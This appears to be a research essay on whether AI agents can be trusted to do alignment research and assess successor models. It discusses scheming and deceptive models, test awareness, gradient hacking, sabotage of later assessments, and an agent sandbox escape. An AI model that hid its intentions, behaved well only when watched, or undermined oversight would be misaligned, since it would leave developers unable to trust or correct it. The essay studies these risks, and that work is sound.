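Suppose that a developer has a model, A, that gave honest answers in every test. The developer is about to train a much more capable model, B, by the same methods, and asks a group of agents whether A's results are a good reason to expect honesty from B. The agents say yes, and give this argument:

1. The tests measured honesty. When A gave a true answer, it was reporting what it believed, not repeating what graders like to hear.

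2. A would have answered the same way if it had been sure that nobody was testing it.

3. Training gave A a general tendency to be honest, and not merely a tendency to avoid lies that people can detect.

4. The same training will give B the same tendency.

5. B will still be honest in situations that A never faced, such as when a lie would help it and nobody could find out.

Therefore B will be honest when it matters.

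Each step sounds reasonable, but if each premise is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the agents are too confident about one premise, and its real probability is 50 per cent, the chance falls to 33 per cent. B might still be honest for some other reason, but the argument would no longer give much reason to think so.

The third premise is a likely place for a shared mistake. A generally honest model and a model that avoids only detectable lies will give the same answers whenever the testers know the truth. Bayes' rule shows how little such tests can reveal about which kind of model A is:

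odds after the tests = odds before × (chance of these results if A is generally honest / chance of these results if A avoids only detectable lies)

Both chances are close to 1, so the fraction is too. Someone who thought general honesty three times as likely as the alternative should still think so after 1,000 perfect results. But an agent that reads "1,000 out of 1,000 honest" in the group's notes could easily mistake it for strong evidence for the third premise, and copies of that agent would probably make the same mistake.

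Researchers can improve on this by asking questions of A that look uncheckable but whose answers they secretly know. If A lies, the third premise is false. If it doesn't, that counts as evidence only if A couldn't tell that they knew the answers, and B will probably be better at telling. Researchers can also compare several generations of models to see whether honesty has held up as ability has grown. If it has, that is good evidence for the fourth premise, but someone still has to argue that nothing important changes between the last model tested and B. Testing B directly would be dangerous, and if B deceived the testers successfully, they would wrongly record its answer as honest.

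A proof wouldn't settle the question either. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the five premises, but researchers lack the definitions of belief and deception needed to prove the premises.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of a direct test is fatal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he points out that he can be confident, before ever handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it, because what he already knows about Bob covers the new situation. By the same reasoning, anyone who doubts that honesty will carry over to B should explain why B's situation differs in a way that matters. One such explanation is that a more capable model may recognise tests or manipulate them. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks more experiments would help. The comparison with Bob is only partly reassuring, though, because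 people have long experience of what other people do with knives, but none of what a model far more capable than its makers does when it can deceive them safely.

### Judging an argument by who produced it

If a reader can't tell whether the honesty argument is right, knowing something about the agents that wrote it might help. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. For example, a physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while someone who can't follow the physics can look at the authors' reputations and the review process.

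Most real judgements combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were far more intelligent, he could invent it, so the same story would be weaker evidence. A polished argument from an AI agent raises the same difficulty. When a human colleague writes one, the reader usually also has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the answer right.

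Carlsmith treats judging an AI agent's process as a question about generalisation. Suppose researchers can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They can train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to predict how well it will do on the third. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do.

But this resembles the honesty argument itself. A developer who trusts the agents because they did well on checkable questions assumes that their reliability carries over to uncheckable ones, which is close to what the agents claim about B. If good behaviour tends not to carry over in this way, both the argument and the developer's reason for trusting the agents that wrote it are wrong. The agents' record is still evidence, but it isn't independent support for their conclusion.

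### Carlsmith's plan to start with empirical research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and an interpretation fits the data. In conceptual research, they can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it. The category doesn't depend on how much insight the work took. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

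He thinks people have evaluated normal science well because they can run repeated experiments and use formal methods such as mathematics. Progress is harder where these are weaker, as in economics. In philosophy and in predicting the long-term future, disagreements are widespread and persistent. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, and thinks it has unusual advantages because researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine every part of the model they are studying.

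His plan is to automate this empirical work first, and then to use large amounts of it to make conceptual work safe to automate. The automated researchers would improve the methods by which people judge both arguments and the agents that produce them. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data. Then see whether scientists from outside the field can use the model to arrive at them.

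- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people find them.

- Train a model only on data up to a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.

- Build a simulated society and have agents predict its future, which the researchers can then run and observe.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developing an automated researcher as good as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He admits that the case for trusting such a researcher is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual work.

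The experiment with planted mistakes comes closest to the honesty argument, and it shows how uncertain the step from empirical to conceptual work is. Suppose reviewers with AI help find 90 out of 100 planted mistakes, an apparent miss rate of 10 per cent. People can plant only mistakes that they can think of. If a fifth of the mistakes in real arguments are of a kind that nobody thinks to plant, and the reviewers find none of those and 90 per cent of the rest, they will miss 28 per cent of all mistakes. The experiment would not reveal the difference. Mistakes that people and models both overlook are the hardest to plant and the most likely to survive in a group of agents.

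Carlsmith points out that philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusions, so researchers could use those judgements as a standard. Testing a method this way would show whether it can match expert opinion, but not how it performs on questions where the experts are wrong.

### Empirical science needs conceptual judgement too

The plan also assumes that people can check empirical work without relying much on conceptual judgement. One reader of Carlsmith's essay disagreed. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two experimental figures, about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would presumably give the same figure. He thought that one of the experiments wasn't measuring reabsorption at all, and that a scientist has to think of that possibility before any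 experiment can test it.

Carlsmith replied that coming up with the idea takes conceptual thinking, but once an agent suggests it, people can check it against the data. His categories concern how ideas are checked. He also expects companies to work hard on making AI good at conceptual thinking, because biology and developing more capable AI require it too.

That answers part of the objection. The reader replied that he can usually verify a flaw once a model points it out, but he can't verify a model's claim that there are none. The TabPFN agent's results, for example, were reproducible, but its conclusion was false. If agents make such a mistake while studying how to catch bad arguments, the resulting method may accept bad arguments.

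In biology, another laboratory usually exposes a mistaken interpretation eventually by measuring the same thing in a different way. Empirical alignment research can correct itself this way too, so the objection doesn't defeat Carlsmith's plan, but it does mean that the first stage will be slower and less certain than the name "empirical" suggests. Carlsmith notes that a company can repeat a training run that failed because of a bad idea, but may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety argument. He also warns that developers may not allow enough time for the research, even if they manage to automate it.

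### Pfau and Leike on shared errors of judgement

In a 2026 comment on *Alignment is not solved*, the alignment researcher Jacob Pfau said he shared Leike's optimism about using AI to speed up alignment research. But he thought Leike had overlooked a risk in how agents would work together, which could be a bigger obstacle than whether a model's judgement is good enough on average. He made three points, and Leike answered each one.

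Pfau first argued that science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another's work, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research, the whole field may make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent group to notice them.

Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about. He expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research but people still evaluate the important results. When people notice a shared error, they can change the agents' instructions to avoid it.

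Such corrections can work once somebody has noticed the problem. They worked in the Bun port and the weak-to-strong experiment, where visible excuses in the code and lower scores had revealed it. But if a group of agents overrates the third premise of the honesty argument, a human reviewer can notice the mistake only by reading the argument, and may find the premise just as convincing as the agents did.

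Pfau also argued that a developer can't pick out the parts of a project that need judgement and check only those. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Any of these choices could be mistaken, and there are too many to check each one twice.

Leike replied that most of these choices arguably don't matter much, but he conceded that getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks is one of the biggest weak points of automated alignment research.

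He is probably right about most choices, but a few can decide the result. In a study of honesty, an agent might have to decide whether an evasive answer counts as honest. Suppose each project involves 200 small choices, only two of which could change the conclusion, and an agent gets each of those two wrong 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrong conclusion is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If 100 agents study the same question and err independently, about ten will be wrong, and the others will contradict them. If the agents are copies that all make the same choices, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all of them are right and a 10 per cent chance that all of them are wrong. The average number of wrong conclusions is the same, but disagreement no longer reveals them. Pfau's second point is therefore much more serious when combined with his first.

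Pfau's third point concerned training. People have so far produced plenty of examples that connect checkable work with good judgement. Mathematicians explain their proofs in prose, and programmers know what well-organised code looks like. As models move beyond what people can do, such examples will become scarcer, and training will depend more on people's ratings of work they don't fully understand. He therefore expects mistakes of judgement to become more common.

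Leike wasn't sure exactly what Pfau meant, but he thought a human-level automated researcher wouldn't have to go far beyond human examples. Developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the work they want to automate. He said it isn't clear how to go much further, but the automated researcher can work on that.

This answer is reasonable where alignment researchers have good judgement, but on a hard-to-supervise task a model would learn their bias too. There also isn't much data to collect, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work. Carlsmith lists this shortage among the practical obstacles.

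### Research taste that people can't inspect

In reply to Leike's third answer, Pfau worried less that models would fail to match human judgement than that they would develop good research taste that people can't follow. A new doctoral student mostly does calculations and experiments that earlier papers suggest. An established researcher has spent years developing a strong sense of what is worth doing, which is hard to put into words. AI agents may soon produce many papers' worth of work in a week, and Pfau expects them to develop the same kind of sense from that work. People would then have to let the agents steer the research using taste that people can't inspect, or hold the agents back and lose much of the benefit. Training the agents to stay close to human judgement might make them unacceptably worse.

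In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike had already suggested ways to work around a lack of good taste. Developers could train models on examples of it, or let agents try a great many things, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times. He added that his team spends only a very small share of its research time on decisions based on taste.

The share of time a task takes is a poor measure of its importance, because choosing the wrong question takes only a moment and can waste months. Filtering findings also requires taste, since someone has to decide which ones are interesting. Repeating experiments helps guard against lucky results but does little to expose shared assumptions. For example, repeating A's honesty tests a thousand times would confirm the scores without revealing whether A avoids only detectable lies.

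People can test some kinds of taste without understanding them. A developer could let the agents choose half of the experiments and human researchers choose the other half, then compare how many methods from each half work on new models. If the agents' choices do better, the developer has reason to trust their taste in experiments of that kind. This test requires a way to count successes, which conceptual research doesn't provide. If the agents had a strong but mistaken sense that the third premise wasn't worth examining, they would produce many papers on other subjects, and people could take the lack of papers on that premise as a sign that it was safe.

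### Are earnest agents any worse than human researchers?

Clymer, writing in a personal capacity, offers the most direct argument against the worry that a model trained by people who don't know the answers will repeat their bad ideas in convincing form. He proposes training agents for "truth-seeking". They would learn to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do, and to report their findings as faithfully as human experts would.

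Graders would judge whether an agent responded sensibly to evidence and identified the important uncertainties, which they could do without knowing the right answer. The developer would choose questions on which the graders had no strong opinion, so that they wouldn't reward agents for agreeing with them. Clymer's example is how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. The developer would train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. When asked whether to release a new model, the advisers would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer. To test this approach, the developer could exclude everything after 2020 from the training data and see whether the agents forecast events well and rediscover key results.

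The agents may still be somewhat biased or eager to please, but Clymer argues that if they mostly try to do the job, as people do, "the situation is no worse than if humans performed their research instead". So the standard is what people would have concluded without the agents, not perfect accuracy. His argument requires that the agents aren't seriously misaligned at the start and don't become so as their work gets harder to check, which they might prevent by monitoring and correcting one another. He doesn't claim that ordinary training will meet either condition.

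The comparison is useful because human experts also fail on hard conceptual questions. It would be unfair to reject an agent's argument about B for being uncertain when no person could do better. But even if each agent is as good as one human researcher, a group of agents may not be as good as a group of researchers. In the earlier five-agent example, a unanimous answer was about three times as likely to be wrong when the agents shared half their draws as when they shared a tenth, even though each agent was equally accurate in both cases. Similarly, if copies of a model share more errors than people do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Human researchers share errors too, and nobody has measured the difference on conceptual questions.

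Clymer proposes his parliament to help with this, and for the same reason suggests training agents to imitate outstanding thinkers from across the political spectrum. Slightly different training conditions probably won't help enough. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Agents that imitated particular people closely might disagree more usefully, but it is unclear how well anyone can build them.

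In the discussion of Clymer's post, a critic raised another problem with the comparison. The critic worried about work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good work, since obviously bad work does little harm. The critic found language models difficult to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because finding and fixing their subtle mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle problems would find them, as long as human graders could recognise such problems during training. That would cover mistakes like the ones graders already catch, but not mistakes the graders make themselves, which an agent can also make without any intent to deceive.

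### Tests of models' conceptual reasoning

Researchers can measure some of this without knowing the answers to the big questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that people agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on the conclusion of a debate. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts rated how central each critique was to the text and how strong, correct and clear it was, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. In the honesty example, nobody can say whether B will be honest, but experts might well agree that "the tests covered only questions with known answers" is a strong objection to the third premise.

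One text in the dataset presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is wrong, though it sounds right, because that premise is only about what someone believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, that all her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without much thought.

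Models were compared on how they rated pairs of critiques of the same text. A model received a penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when the experts' scores were further apart. Random ratings averaged a penalty of 0.173. GPT-5 did best at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. More capable models generally did better, so this kind of judgement seems to improve along with other abilities. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

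Letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over. Leike's best guess in *Alignment is not solved* is that Anthropic hasn't made progress on fuzzy tasks because the ones his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If either is right, giving agents more time to think may improve their proofs much more than their arguments.

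The scores have limits as a measure of good judgement. Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the ranking compares models with her ratings. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well just by recognising their style. Cooper reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI raters, which would have caught some oversights but could also have moved her ratings towards opinions that the models share. The researchers picked many of the model-written critiques because the best AI judges disagreed about them. This method would have missed a bad critique that fooled every judge equally, though the researchers also added some that the judges had rated highly by mistake.

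A larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, has 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, credits the dataset to a team at Redwood Research and scores models by how closely their ratings correlate with the experts'. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a Conceptual Reasoning Index that combines LMCA with two other benchmarks. A high correlation would show that a model usually agrees with experts, but the model could still get a small group of arguments wrong every time.

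Training can improve these judgements. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on the experts' ratings agreed with the experts considerably better on critiques it hadn't seen. The model kept its advantage after the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just learned to recognise a style. Most of the improvement came from spotting weak critiques, many of them written by models. A judge like this could filter out a lot of bad arguments before people read them, but it might help less with an otherwise good argument that has one hidden flaw.

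How well models reason about moral questions depends on the test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. Their moral reasoning had appeared limited on MoReBench, an earlier benchmark that scored their answers against rubrics written by people.

All these tests measure models working alone. There seems to be no published test of conceptual reasoning in groups of agents, so nobody knows whether discussion would have helped Claude Opus 4 see its mistake about Aunt Dahlia or spread the mistake to others. The rated arguments would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could have five copies of a model rate the critiques separately, then read one another's reasons and rate them again. They could count how many weak critiques all five accepted before and after, and repeat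 the test with models from five companies. Rating critiques is much simpler than judging a long chain of premises like the one about B, but the experiment would provide the first direct evidence on how agents influence one another when argument is the only check.

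## Adding up the evidence: the safety assessment of the next model

Before a developer deploys a new model, somebody has to weigh all the evidence about it, from benchmark scores to arguments like the one about model B, and decide whether it is safe enough. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment (OSA), which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. It could be a formal report, a collection of test results with a conclusion, or one expert's judgement. An OSA may rely on every kind of work discussed so far, so an error in any of them can end up in it. Whoever writes the OSA can also introduce a new error when combining results that are themselves good.

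### A chain of models that assess one another

Bowkis and colleagues describe the handover plan as a chain that starts with Agent 0, a model that isn't scheming and can do useful alignment research. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on Agent 1 and produce an OSA for it. If the OSA is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, whose copies join the work on Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each model can do the research its successor requires if the successor is only slightly more capable.

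Early in the chain, agents run experiments, while people decide what the results mean and assemble the OSA. Later, agents propose their own methods and measures of alignment, and write more and more of the OSA. People then act rather like a funding body that reviews the results of a grant. If an agent invents a flawed measure at that stage, the flaw carries over into every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure.

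An OSA has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them, and anyone can check whether it did. A developer can't check its OSAs this way, because it releases only a few models a year and may never find out whether one of them was scheming. If the new model will also do alignment research, the OSA has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model that follows.

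The process can go wrong because a paper is wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure. In one of their examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. The model under test could see the name and behave well, and the agent would then report the good behaviour as evidence of safety. In an aggregation-level failure, every paper is correct, including its stated uncertainty, but the OSA treats the papers as more independent than they are.

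An honest error at one link can also lead to sabotage at the next. If an error lets a scheming Agent 3 pass its safety assessment, Agent 3 will help to assess Agent 4 and could sabotage the work.

### Ten reassuring papers and one shared assumption

Suppose that researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers, each describing a different test, and all ten results are reassuring. A model that isn't scheming passes each test with probability 0.8, and a scheming model with probability 0.4. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds that the model is scheming. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so

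odds after ten papers = 0.25 × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ = 0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024

which is a probability of about 0.02 per cent. Most people would consider that very good news.

Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption, such as that the model can't tell when researchers are testing it. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of a theory about how models behave, the persona selection model, which all ten papers take to be correct. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, and that a scheming model then passes each test with probability 0.8, just as a harmless one does. The chance of ten reassuring results is

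if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108

if it isn't: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The odds of scheming are now 0.25 × 0.0108 / 0.107 ≈ 0.025, a probability of about 2.5 per cent. That is roughly 100 times the first figure, although none of the ten papers has a mistake in its results.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | With the shared assumption |
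|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

With one to three papers, the shared assumption makes only a modest difference. After ten, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false, and more papers of the same kind don't reduce that chance. The evidence can never strengthen the case against scheming by more than a factor of ten, however many papers the agents write.

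Agents could therefore do far more good by studying the assumption than by writing an eleventh paper. If they reduced the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.3 per cent. One new test of the same strength that didn't depend on the assumption would instead halve the probability, to about 1.2 per cent.

The risk also grows with each model in the chain. If each of ten successive models had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of scheming, the chance that at least one was scheming would be about 22 per cent. If all ten assessments relied on the same assumption, that chance would be lower, but several scheming models in a row could pass.

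The example is generous in some ways. It treats the assumption as equally likely to be false whether or not the model is scheming, but a scheming model may be more likely to notice tests. If the assumption had a 30 per cent chance of being false for a scheming model, the final probability would be about 7 per cent. The example also has only one shared assumption, and the person doing the calculation knows about it.

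In a real assessment, some of the shared assumptions will be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to the agents' common weights and training, the human reviewers' common biases, and the reuse of methods and concepts in the research itself. A reviewer who compares papers two at a time can easily notice that two use the same technique, but may miss a link among several papers. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts: whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, yet together they determine the third.

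Errors in different papers can also become linked suddenly. If a new model learns gradient hacking, which means influencing its own training to protect its goals, every paper that had ruled this out could become unreliable at the same time.

### Are agents' errors harder to find than people's?

Human researchers make mistakes and share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors in agents' research may be harder to find, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

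1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Where people's judgement is flawed, this removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. There is some indirect evidence for this, such as GPT-5's convincing but false proofs. But this doesn't show that training on human approval made the errors harder to spot, or that experts would have caught a person's errors sooner.

2. Agents may make alien mistakes, ones that a person would be unlikely to make and that a reviewer wouldn't look for. The file name above is an invented example. Models can, however, recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test might give itself away without any obvious label. Against this, many of the errors in the earlier cases were very human ones, such as concluding from six failed attempts that nothing would work.

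3. Agents' work is more correlated, because they share weights, data and training. This has the best support, since even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers. What's missing is a comparison with human researchers working on the same questions.

4. Agents can produce far more research, which leaves more room for hidden links. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while 1,000 papers form 499,500. Large volumes already cause trouble for reviewers, as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts showed, but it is still a prediction that volume will lead to a badly wrong OSA.

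5. A solution for a superhuman system may depend on arguments that people can't follow. This is a prediction too. Mathematicians already have proofs that they don't fully understand, but Lean can check those, and there is no equivalent for a safety argument.

Agents have advantages as well. A developer can keep complete logs of their work and have other agents repeat it, which is rarely possible with a human research group. This should help most with errors in individual papers. But repeating the work in all ten papers in the example would confirm their results without testing the assumption they share.

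### Why nobody can safely run the decisive test

In most fields, people tend to discover mistakes when they rely on the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment researchers can't count on this. Griffin wrote the note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team and says that little of it is new.

His argument starts from a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the patients may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

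Capabilities research has useful options between these extremes. It's hard to judge whether an agent's document about company culture is good, but a company can use the document and track profits. People may disagree about a research idea, but if it is good, benchmark scores should eventually improve. Some of these tests risk losing money or being sued, but even an irresponsible company could probably run several and learn from each.

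The most direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it did, nobody could go back and adjust its weights. A safe alternative is to reward agents for research that looks good to human reviewers, but the agents might learn only to make their research look good. Griffin thinks much depends on whether researchers can find tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct. If they can't, automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if alignment is solvable in principle.

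Even deployment would provide decisive evidence only if something went wrong. A scheming model might behave well for months while it waited for a better opportunity, so early good behavior would be weak evidence that the OSA was right.

The argument applies best to systems that could do irreversible damage. Developers still learn a lot from the failures of today's models. The attack on Hugging Face showed directly that OpenAI's sandboxes didn't contain its agents, and the company was able to stop the agents and change its safeguards. Such lessons help with the next model only to the extent that it fails in similar ways and isn't much better at hiding its failures.

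### Easier tasks, smaller questions and fewer papers

Developers may not get a second chance, so Bowkis and colleagues want agents that judge evidence reliably the first time. They consider two main ways to train such agents, and a way to reduce the amount of evidence that has to go into an OSA.

One approach is to train agents on a task that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to the real task. If the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, a developer could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which have known answers. An agent that does this well has probably learned something about what drives a model's behaviour.

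But the predictor has learned to predict the results of tests that may not measure honesty, and the training task can't be better than the tests it uses. The model described earlier, which avoids only the lies people can detect, would pass every existing test. A perfect predictor would predict this and get full marks without being any better at designing a test that the model would fail.

Models' skill at writing is little evidence that this approach works, since they learned it from reliable human feedback. To find out whether a skill carries over, researchers need either a theory that predicts when it will or a way to grade the real task. They could use recently finished research projects as stand-ins for the real task, as they could to measure a miss rate. Using an older, weaker model would give them more projects to choose from. The experiment would be worthwhile, but the projects would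 have to resemble the safety assessment of a more capable model, and no finished project quite does.

The other approach, scalable oversight, splits a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two agents argue for opposite answers, and a person judges only the step they disagree on. This works well for a deductive argument, because if the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong and the opposing agent can point to it.

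Some of the smaller questions in an OSA are still hard. A judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model that was deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about whether the next model is scheming, and experts could easily disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

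A judge could examine the ten papers one at a time and correctly conclude that each result is twice as likely from a harmless model as from a scheming one. Multiplying these ten correct answers would still give the wrong figure, 0.02 per cent. An opposing agent couldn't win by attacking any single paper, because the error lies in how the OSA combines them. The agent would have to look for assumptions that all ten papers share, which a copy of the model that wrote the papers might not do.

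Bayesian belief networks, which are already used in safety engineering, offer a partial answer. They are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with a probability for each link. The calculation with the shared assumption is a very small network. These diagrams make it much harder to count the same evidence ten times, but only for assumptions that somebody has included. A cautious developer could add one more entry for a shared fault that nobody has thought of. If that fault had a 5 per cent chance of undermining every test, the probability of scheming in the example could never fall below about 1.2 per cent. The 5 per cent would be a guess, but leaving out the entry means assuming that the chance is zero.

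Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers that keep as much of the original information as possible. A separate agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, with better predictions earning a higher score. People would have much less to read, and an OSA would have fewer results to combine. This seems better than having an agent pick out the most important existing papers, which would require people to trust its choice.

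The score measures how faithful the new papers are to the originals, not whether the research was right. If the original papers share a false assumption, a condensed version that repeats it will score well. The author might not need to state the assumption, because a reader that is a copy of the same model may make it anyway. A reader from another company would probably help, since the author would then have to state more of its premises. A condensed paper could also make a hidden premise easier for people to notice, if it appeared once in ten pages rather than in passing throughout a thousand.

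All these remedies need testing, and one test looks fairly easy to run. Researchers could have agents forecast groups of events that have a common cause, such as election results in neighbouring districts, and see whether the agents treat the events as linked. Testing the people is harder. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty work from a model, without telling them, to see whether they would notice. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would be unlikely to find subtle ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work as designed, though something similar might.

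### Will people simply trust agents' papers less?

Readers of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues raised several objections online. One thought that it overstated the danger of overconfidence, because people usually give less weight to work they have delegated to someone they don't fully trust. Developers would know that some of the agents' papers were bad but not which ones, so a million papers might change their opinions only as much as a few thousand by human researchers. They would waste a lot of effort but would mostly stay close to their original opinions.

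This is plausible, but it depends on how people apply the discount. Suppose a sceptical reader of the ten papers treats each result as 0.9 times as likely from a scheming model as from a harmless one, instead of half as likely. The probability of scheming then falls only to 8 per cent, which is more cautious than the 2.5 per cent calculated earlier. After 100 papers, however, it is below 0.001 per cent. Trusting each paper less therefore only delays the mistake. Preventing it requires a limit on how much all the papers together can prove. People also may not become more sceptical as the number of papers grows. At the software company that doubled its output, human reviewers looked at a smaller share of the changes.

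In the same discussion, someone agreed that it was hard to know how far to trust agents' work and had been building software to help. The software lets a reader repeat each project's work with one click, and it shows the project's hypothesis and any datasets or assumptions it shares with other projects. A reader could then see at once, for example, that a fault in one dataset would invalidate three results. So far the software hasn't been useful enough to replace the builder's normal way of working.

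Another reader compared the problem to the financial crisis of 2008. Analysts had priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that used correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Each calculation looked fine, but the total was disastrously wrong when prices fell. The reader doubted that better aggregation would have caught this, because nobody inside the process had reason to question the framing. If that's right, diagrams and debates among similar agents won't be enough, and developers will need outsiders who don't share the agents' framing.

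An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought the problem was narrower than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for situations missing from the list. This turns part of a vague judgement into something measurable. The engineer acknowledged that this method doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, and that the hardest part is testing a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

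One reader also wondered whether the paper was criticising too modest a plan. Many people hope that AI systems will build a complete theory of alignment, not just a safety assessment for the next model. A good theory could replace much loosely connected evidence. But somebody would still have to judge whether it described the actual model, and that judgement would be part of an OSA.

### What Anthropic's assessments combine

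The closest current equivalent of an OSA is the alignment section of a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined evidence from pilot use, cheating observed during training, an automated audit and testing by outsiders. It also studied specific problems such as destructive actions and dishonesty. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated topics including reward hacking, the ability to carry out sabotage, and awareness of being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite a staff survey in the Opus 4.6 card as an example of how people might assemble an OSA informally.

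This evidence is more varied than ten similar papers would be, which helps because staff who use a model for real work may notice problems that an artificial test would miss. But several kinds of evidence could still fail together if the model were good at hiding its intentions. Anthropic acknowledges this in its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, but judges that the model's ability to deceive wasn't great enough to invalidate the evidence. It rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

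That view plays the same role as the shared assumption in the example, so the evidence for it matters more than another audit. Part of that evidence is Opus 4.6's similarity to earlier models, which Anthropic lists in a risk report as a reason to doubt that deception is undermining the company's tests. This argument is reasonable when a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, but weaker if the earlier models' good results also depended on those models being poor at deception.

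Researchers can test the assumption more directly. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. The company called this moderately concerning but released the model. Researchers can learn more about the shared assumption from one such experiment than from many ordinary tests, whatever the result.

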